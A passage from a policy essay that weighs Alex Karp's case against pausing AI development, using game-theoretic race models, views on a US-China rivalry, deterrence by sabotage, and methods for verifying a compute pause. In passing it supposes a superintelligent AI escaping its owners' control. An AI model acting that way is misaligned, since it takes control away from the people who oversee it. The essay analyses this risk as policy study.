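AI also differs from missiles as a deterrent, because a government can display its missiles without making them less useful. If it shows that its AI can break into a rival's power grid, the rival will look for the vulnerability and fix it. If it keeps that ability secret, the rival won't be deterred, or will have to guess what the AI can do and may guess wrong.

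Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, raised a different worry in *Army of None* (2018), that opposing autonomous systems might react to each other so quickly that a small clash would become a "flash war" before any commander understood what was happening. He took the idea from stock markets, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes in this way. Markets have circuit breakers that stop trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority can force two armies to pause.

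Karp responds to this sort of criticism that adversaries will build the weapons anyway, so America can only choose whether to have them too. He also wants people to oversee military AI. His response is reasonable against someone who wants America to disarm alone, but much weaker against Scharre, because human oversight slows a weapon down. If the adversary has no scruples, as Karp believes, American commanders will be under pressure to remove that oversight to keep up.

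### Adoption, and what Beijing wants

A country wins the race for adoption by getting more out of AI than other countries do, in factories and hospitals as well as offices. This race has no end. Germany can become richer by using AI well without making France poorer, and a country that is slow to start can buy the technology later, usually at a lower price. Karp has talked about AI "haves and have-nots", and Palantir sells software that helps the have-nots catch up. People who fall behind may really suffer, but many countries would be somewhere between the two extremes, which is very different from having one winner and one loser.

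Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who specialises in Chinese AI policy, thinks the race to adopt technology decides which countries become powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and found that the countries that rose had spread new technologies widely, and that who invented them mattered less. Spreading them took decades and depended on things like training enough ordinary engineers. If he is right, a lead in adopting AI could last far longer than a lead in models, but being a few months ahead at the start would hardly matter.

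The Chinese government seems to take a similar view. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to make use of AI, not to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Chan said they were working on everything from chips to applications to do this. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports Chan's reading. It aimed for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and covered industries from farming to health care.

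Chinese companies are less uniform. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete differently from American ones, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on their industry. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but Brookings finds that the industry as a whole cares more about making models efficient and getting people to use them. Spending plans are consistent with this. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, whereas Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

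China already leads in some measures of adoption. Rogelberg reports that it installs more industrial robots than any other country and produces more AI patents and publications. These measures are imperfect because many factory robots repeat a fixed movement and need no advanced AI, and a patent may never become a product. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) quotes the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree as saying that robotics is approaching its own "ChatGPT moment", though he added that this would still need breakthroughs in software.

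All this makes it unlikely that Beijing is now in an all-out sprint for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but it may start one later. China can't buy enough chips, which gives its government good reason to say that it prefers efficient models. The government might change its mind if it had more chips or if an American lab showed that superintelligence was close. Even if China still cared mostly about adoption, it could overtake the United States without trying to if American development stopped for long enough.

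But adoption is Karp's weakest reason for opposing a pause. Companies could keep installing existing models while the labs stopped training better ones. Most companies have barely begun to use the models they already have, and a pause in training might even let them catch up.

### Others who want America to win

Many people share Karp's wish for America to win, but they disagree about why. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known case for the strong sense of winning in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research and produce superintelligence by about the end of the decade, and thought that whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. David Sacks disagreed, writing on X in August 2025 that people who predicted one model would improve itself and leave the others behind had been wrong,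 because the leading models were still close together.

Eric Schmidt's views have changed since he spoke against a pause in 2023. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that a country trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project. That August, he and Selina Xu wrote in The New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI and pay more attention to using the AI it already had, as China was doing.

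| | Is AI dangerous? | Will someone gain a decisive lead? | What should America do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karp | Yes, but being left behind is probably worse | Yes, either America or China | Keep building, and arm its forces with AI |
| Trump | The warnings are exaggerated | Yes: "whoever wins AI, wins" | Stay ahead, with few rules |
| Sacks | He doubts the stories of runaway AI | Probably not | Get the world to use American chips and models |
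| Schmidt | Yes | Perhaps, but trying for one invites sabotage | Deter rivals, and adopt AI faster |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, and soon | Guard the labs, and run a government-led project |

Karp agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI is dangerous and that one side will win, but they want a lead for different reasons. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of perhaps two years so that America could slow down and use some of it for safety, since careful work would be nearly impossible with a rival two months behind. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) makes a milder version of this argument. It recommends extending the lead over China to allow more time to manage the risks and to give America more leverage in international negotiations.

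Karp has not said how far ahead America would have to be before he would slow down. He says he would stop if there were no adversaries, but not that he would slow down if America were two years ahead. His Senate statement suggests that he wouldn't, at least in military AI.

Whether selling chips abroad helps the United States win depends on what winning means. If it means selling American technology to most of the world, as Sacks has suggested, then chip exports are a way to win. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for a quarter of the revenue. To someone who thinks the race is for superintelligence, this looks like helping a rival.

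### What Karp would put up with in order to win

Karp told Axios that the rules would depend on the winner, and he had in mind civil liberties as well as weapons. He treated surveillance at home as a lesser danger than a world led by China, where he thought Americans would have far fewer rights. The blunter claim that he prefers a surveillance state to China winning the race comes from Gizmodo's headline.

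Critics think Karp is helping to build a police state. In April 2025, after Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired Palantir to build software for tracking migrants, the investor Paul Graham accused the company of "building the infrastructure of the police state". The next month, 13 former employees accused Palantir's leaders in a public letter of abandoning its founding principles.

Karp said on CNBC in June 2025 that Palantir was not surveilling Americans, and he has long argued that its software protects civil liberties because it limits what each user can see and records what they look at. Those controls are useful against an official who looks up a former girlfriend, but they do much less to restrain a government that decides to watch a whole group of people, because the government sets the limits and reads the records.

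Karp's argument is stronger when he compares the two countries. China's government censors the internet and locks up its critics, and someone who values liberty could reasonably prefer an intrusive American government to a world dominated by Beijing. But this comparison would justify more surveillance only if watching Americans made their country more likely to win, which is a separate claim and much harder to defend. None of America's advantages in the race, from its chips to the researchers who move there from China, depends on watching Americans.

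## Why a rival could make a pause irrational

Even if nobody can win the AI race outright, a rival could make it foolish for the United States to pause. Some leaders of frontier labs accept this. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January, when someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

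Hassabis and Amodei would stop if others did, but Karp is sure that others won't. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show how much they actually disagree.

### Two countries, four outcomes

Suppose two countries each decide whether to pause or race. As an illustration, say the outcome is worth 3 to each country if both pause and 1 if both race, while a country that pauses when the other races gets 0. Both would rather pause together than race together, but each most fears pausing alone.

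The result depends on what a country gets if it races while the other pauses. Suppose racing alone is worth 4, because the winner gains a large advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since a country gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to pause don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

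Now suppose AI is so dangerous that racing alone is worth only 2. Pausing is then better than racing if the rival pauses, by 3 to 2, but racing is still better if the rival races. This is called an assurance game. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above 1/2.

Detecting cheating early lowers that threshold. If a country that has paused can quickly find out that its rival hasn't, it can restart before losing much, so pausing alone might be worth 0.5. Pausing is then worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p), which makes it the better choice when p is above 1/3.

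| | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | When is it best to pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | When the rival's chance of pausing is above 1/2 |
| Assurance game with early detection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | When the rival's chance of pausing is above 1/3 |

Early detection solves the prisoner's dilemma only if it reduces the payoff from racing alone from 4 to less than 3, the payoff when both countries pause. It might do that if the country that paused could restart and catch up quickly. If detection only reduces that country's losses, its rival still gains by cheating.

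The payoffs are also matters of opinion. If Washington thinks racing alone is worth 2 and Beijing thinks it is worth 4, Beijing will race, and Washington will race too if it realises this. An agreement requires both governments to fear AI, and the American president has called warnings about it exaggerated.

### Which game Karp has in mind

In 2023, Karp wrote of America's adversaries, "They will proceed." His prediction leaves open what they would prefer, but it sets p at zero, and racing is then the right choice in both games. Karp can therefore defend racing without deciding which game he is in.

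Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game matters once someone proposes an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race even if it were certain that America had stopped. In an assurance game, China may be racing only because it expects America to race, so Karp's prediction could be true today but false under a treaty.

Karp's willingness to pause a dangerous technology in a world without adversaries doesn't show that he would accept a joint pause with China. China would still have its army and its engineers, and America could still get further ahead by breaking the agreement. Karp may think that beating China is worth a risk he would never take for economic growth alone. If so, racing alone is worth 4 to him.

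Some of his other remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma. He told Axios he was "concerned that we fail in America and that we don't dominate", and a joint pause can't give anyone dominance. He also told the Senate that America should seize its advantage in military AI whatever its adversaries did. That is very close to the textbook definition of a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does.

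But Karp told Fortune that he would accept heavy legal limits if he knew the adversaries wouldn't build military AI, which is how someone in an assurance game would talk if they thought p was close to zero. Both remarks are about military AI, so he can't have meant them for different technologies. The Fortune remark is more recent and more specific, so it is a slightly better guide to what he thinks now, though it is weak evidence that he holds a whole theory.

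Karp's line that either America or China will win could also mean that one side's gain is always the other's loss. If so, no agreement could benefit both, and there would be nothing to negotiate. But Karp also says that AI is dangerous to society, and if it could harm both countries, both could gain from avoiding that harm.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

Karp's case against a unilateral pause is strong. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing, but their numerical example illustrates his argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because holding back carries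 the greater risk.

An agreement could change the 20 per cent chance that China would go ahead, though. If it cut that chance to 5 per cent, then by the same reasoning the United States should hold back. The case against a unilateral pause depends on this probability, and a joint pause is an attempt to lower it.

A few people would pause even if the rival did not. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb, on the fear that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. In the example above, he would have valued pausing alone at more than 1, so pausing would have been his best choice whatever the rival did. Karp clearly disagrees, and so do most people who want AI to slow down.

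Critics of a pause often don't distinguish between a pause by the US alone and one that China joins. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as objecting that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A moratorium would have that effect if only Americans obeyed it.

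A government can also offer to pause only if its rival does too. If the rival refuses, nobody pauses, and both countries get 1, as they would have anyway. If the rival accepts and cheats, the damage depends on how soon someone notices. Karp's warning that adversaries won't pause is therefore no reason not to make the offer, though a warning that they would cheat might be one.

A pause on frontier models has to include only the countries that can build them, which leaves out Russia and Iran. Karp's case would be stronger if a pause had to include every adversary he names. If China, Russia and Iran each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding back, all three would do so only 51 per cent of the time, barely above the example's threshold of 1/2. Many more countries would have to sign an agreement on military AI, since a country can put somebody else's model into a drone.

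### How a race makes AI more dangerous

In the examples so far, the danger of AI is a fixed number, but a company in a hurry may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

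A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is low, a weak team can win by being reckless.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se, the difference between winning and letting a rival win. But the team also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the expected loss balance when s = μ/(en), so every team is less careful when enmity (e) is higher or there are more teams (n).

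If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader's safety is s. The runner-up can draw level only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most careful the leader can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The leader can therefore be completely safe when it is far ahead, but it takes no precautions when a rival is level with it.

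Armstrong and colleagues derive these formulas for the chance of a disaster:

| What each team knows | When μ is low | When μ is high |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 |

For two teams, they give the following risks:

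| What each team knows | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 42% |

When μ is 2, halving the enmity nearly halves the risk for teams that know something about their capabilities. Adding teams can be even worse than raising enmity. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities face no risk of disaster, but five such teams face a 60 per cent risk.

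Knowing more often raises the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, while a team that has to guess can't react in the same way. But in some cases, such as when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is lower if everyone knows everything than if each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows only that it is weak will gamble, while a team that can see it has a clear lead can relax.

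Karp could cite this model in support, since a large American lead would let American labs be more careful. But in the model, the way people talk about the rivalry could also affect how dangerous it is. Karp has said that being left behind is "probably the biggest danger now." If he meant that losing is as bad as a disaster, his enmity would be about 1, though he may only have meant that losing is more likely.

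The model also leaves out the choice Karp is arguing about, because no team in it can stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by sharing technology, merging or agreeing to be careful. But their result about knowledge is a problem for such agreements, since inspectors who reveal how far a rival has got may encourage the race they were sent to prevent. It would be safer if inspectors could confirm that a country had stopped without revealing its progress.

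### How frightened a country has to be

Roussel and colleagues adapted this approach to ask when a state would stop developing superintelligence out of pure self-interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, so they had a stake in the answer. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. C is how bad a catastrophe would be, relative to a safe victory worth 1.

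If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race, in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

A leader who thinks that losing control of AI could end civilisation would put C far above 1.6, but one who thinks the warnings are exaggerated might not. The thresholds also depend on how much the loser keeps, and fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if it keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning. Anyone who doubts that either side can win outright therefore has more reason to think a pause could work.

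The results change when one state is ahead. If the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning when both states behave the same way, it will pause once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. But the state behind will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it.

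This result partly supports Karp. In September he said America had "an enormous advantage of production" in AI, IANS reported. If he is right, America can be careful without falling behind, but China also has more reason to cheat than it would in an even race.

The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In the model, a state that "pauses" can still be the first to build superintelligence, so it is choosing a slower and safer project. A state that had stopped completely would have no chance of winning until it started again.

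### Seeing the other side stop

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, but real governments would watch and respond to each other. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model this for two firms and note that it may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm develops a technology until it decides to stop, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both. The danger comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built.

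A firm has reason to continue while the percentage gain in its profits is larger than the added risk. If another month of work would raise its profits by 2 per cent and add a 1 per cent risk of disaster, it continues. Eventually the risk outweighs the gain, even for a firm that assumes its rival will not advance. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past that point. A firm can safely stop there without a treaty because it knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

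If a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, neither may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. With faster monitoring, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may go somewhat too far. The faster the monitoring, the less they overshoot.

The firms also need to trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At intermediate levels, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop.

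Karp's certainty that adversaries "will proceed" puts him at the bottom of this scale. His advice to race would be rational there, but it would lead to ruin if both sides followed it. China's leaders also have to judge whether America would ever stop, and Karp and Trump have given them good reason to doubt it.

Governments differ from these firms in two ways. A firm that stops can't restart, whereas a country can end a pause, which makes a pause less frightening to try but harder for a rival to rely on. The firms also know how great the danger is and agree about it, while governments are far from doing either.

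### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it. They accept that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a country which believed all this should be terrified of a race, for three reasons.

If China believed that American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States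 would have no time for safety.

If superintelligence were that powerful, losing control of it would also be worse, because an AI that could defeat every army could defeat its owner's. Loss of control would be more likely too. Rivals would keep up with slower progress, so only very rapid progress could give one country such an advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to learn how to control the AI.

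Even an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. A president, general or company with sole control of superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, and elections and courts might not restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does best by cooperating if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above 1/9. The worse a race would be compared with restraint, the less trust a country needs, so they think imperfect checks could be enough.

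Katzke and Futerman's argument works much better against Aschenbrenner than against Karp. Aschenbrenner holds the premises they attack, but Karp talks mainly about AI for soldiers and companies and has said little about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They want a treaty only on superintelligence projects. Karp could accept every step of their argument and still want America to build AI weapons as fast as possible.

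The assumption that governments mainly want to survive may also be wrong. A government that wants to dominate others gains more by racing while they pause than by pausing too, and Karp says he wants America to dominate.

A shared danger may also fail to restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to AGI in which the players carry on however large the catastrophe might be. This could happen in the first example, for instance, if China will build a dangerous AI whatever America does. If everyone loses 100 as a result, America gets −99 by racing and −100 by pausing. The loss is enormous, but America suffers it either way, so racing is still better by 1.

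This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which it does, because competitors lead each other to take less care. The objection is also much weaker if America can offer to pause on condition that China does too, since China's decision may then depend on America's.

It is also possible that no other country is racing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four main assumptions behind the case for a race, one of which is that some other country is already racing or is likely to start. Beijing appears to prefer putting AI to use, which makes that assumption doubtful at present, though an all-out American push to build AGI might make it true.

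### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Karp might prefer a form of restraint that requires no trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War. Countries can already sabotage each other's AI projects, with cyberattacks for example. If each expects its rivals to wreck any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that they are describing this situation, not calling for attacks.

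In the first example, the threat of sabotage reduces the value of racing alone. If that value falls from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Pausing alone also becomes less dangerous, because a country that has stopped can still prevent its rival from finishing. This fits Karp's view that negotiation often depends on a credible threat of force.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to detect, but a government might not know that a rival's AI was close to becoming decisive until it was too late, or might panic over a project that was nowhere near that point. An attack on a data centre might delay a project by only a few months, particularly if the owner had copies of the model elsewhere. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, has argued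 that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Sabotage could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A country that had just lost a data centre would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the attack was a limited warning or the start of a larger attack. The two governments therefore have a reason to want a hotline even in a system built on threats.

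Karp would probably find it harder to accept that, under MAIM, the same threats that stop China from gaining sole control of superintelligence would also stop the United States from becoming as dominant as he wants.

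## Whether the two countries could check each other's compliance

Karp treats an adversary's promise to hold back as worthless, but Vice-President JD Vance seems less certain. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the remark in a technical proposal for checking whether China has paused.

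A government doesn't have to trust its rival if it can detect cheating early enough to respond. How hard it is to detect cheating in time depends on what the two governments have agreed to.

### What each step would require

Talks and an incident channel need almost no checking, because a government loses little if the other side is dishonest. Shared testing standards need some checking, because a country could test a weaker model than the one it uses. Open-weight models are easy to check because the rival can download them and repeat the tests, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. With closed models, the rival would have to trust the results or ask for access that no company would like to give.

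Limits on training need much more checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that there are no unknown ones. A joint pause would be no easier to check, because data centres would go on serving customers, and a data centre looks the same whether it is running an existing model or training a more capable one.

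Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their methods would miss a model running on a few chips in a drone. So nobody could assure Karp today that adversaries weren't building military AI, which was his condition for accepting heavy legal limits. A limit on training frontier models is more realistic to check, and there are several ways to do it.

| Method | What it detects | How to evade it | Does it exist today? |
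|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggle them, or make them at home | Partly: companies have sales records, but there is no complete register |
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Use small sites, or disguise a large one | Yes |
| Inspections | Missing or undeclared chips at a known site | Show inspectors dummy equipment | Yes, for export controls |
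| Location checks by signal delay | Chips that have left their declared location | Keep them unplugged | The technology exists, but export enforcers don't use it |
| Network taps and power sensors | Training disguised as other work | Tamper with the devices, or fake the records | Mostly unbuilt |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Exploit a flaw or a hidden backdoor | Basic versions only |
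| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything that enough people know about | Use a small, loyal team | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make the special memory the chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that monitors could follow every new AI chip from these factories to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

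Checking China's compliance will get harder as China makes more of its own components. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Foreign sales records will then miss more of China's chips, and monitors would need access to factories inside China.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the others, but would still have roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those would fill Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia several times over, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

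Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, though the test included very few small ones.

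Power records have a similar limit. An electricity company can spot a site that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but the site could be an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but there may be 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. China would also have to hand over the records, whereas satellites can observe sites without its permission.

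Outsiders can already detect a data centre as large as Huawei's, whose computers draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). But Cottier and Bye's highest estimate of its computing power was about four times their lowest. Satellites can show that a huge data centre exists, but not whether a third of its chips have been moved elsewhere.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because secret data centres look so hard to find.

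A hidden site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have less than a tenth of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre. Its owner would soon fall behind in an open race, but not during a pause, when its competitors would have stopped advancing.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Inspectors can count chips at a known site and compare serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. They write about American export controls, though they think the same methods could later help police a treaty.

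Avellar and Grunewald also describe how someone might fool an inspector. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced equipment that had already gone to China with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and test whether the machines work. A government would have far more resources for such a deception than three individuals.

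The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces the controls, has a small budget and old technology, so Avellar and Grunewald look for cheaper checks. One is to ask an owner at short notice to send back a few chips chosen at random, which the owner can't do if those chips have already been sold. Another is to have a trusted server send a chip a message and time the reply. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't reply sooner than light could make the round trip, so a quick reply proves that it is nearby. This method can't locate a chip that is unplugged in a warehouse.

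A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and network taps could record that traffic. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of the declared work on computers that both countries trusted and see whether the results matched. Power sensors could help them check that the declared work accounted for everything the data centre had done.

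It would be hard to find equipment that both countries trust, because each would suspect a recording device made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Security features inside the chips could reveal even more, but each country would then have to rely on the chips' manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which suggests that Beijing would be suspicious of an American chip designed to report how it is used.

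Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, and a country that cheated would have to defeat all of them at once. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make much more progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need little new technology. A secret project to train a frontier model would probably involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report it.

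Whistleblowers would be much more likely to come forward in America. More than a thousand employees of American labs signed July's open letter, while a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project could expect to go to prison. If each country relied mainly on the other's whistleblowers, China would learn more than the United States. An agreement that satisfied Karp would need checks that work equally well in a country where people are afraid to speak.

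The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing might also learn how to attack it or steal from it. Both countries have reason to worry about this.

### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

Most proposals for limiting AI training set a threshold, an amount of compute above which training is illegal or needs permission. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the level at which training becomes illegal ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold disagreement about where danger begins. The right threshold also changes every year.

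Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

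Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes a data centre with 100,000 chips, and that the number needed falls as fast as these costs. In less than 11 months, the number would drop below 10,000, the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. It would be about 7,700 after a year and 46 after three years.

This calculation exaggerates the problem for a limit on training, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, not of training them. Some of the fall in cost also comes from cheaper chips and price cuts, which don't reduce the computation needed. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that rate, the project would stay above 10,000 chips for a little over two years.

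| Chips needed | If the number falls 13-fold a year | If it falls 5-fold a year | If it halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After one year | 7,700 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| After two years | 590 | 4,000 | 12,500 |
| After three years | 46 | 800 | 4,400 |

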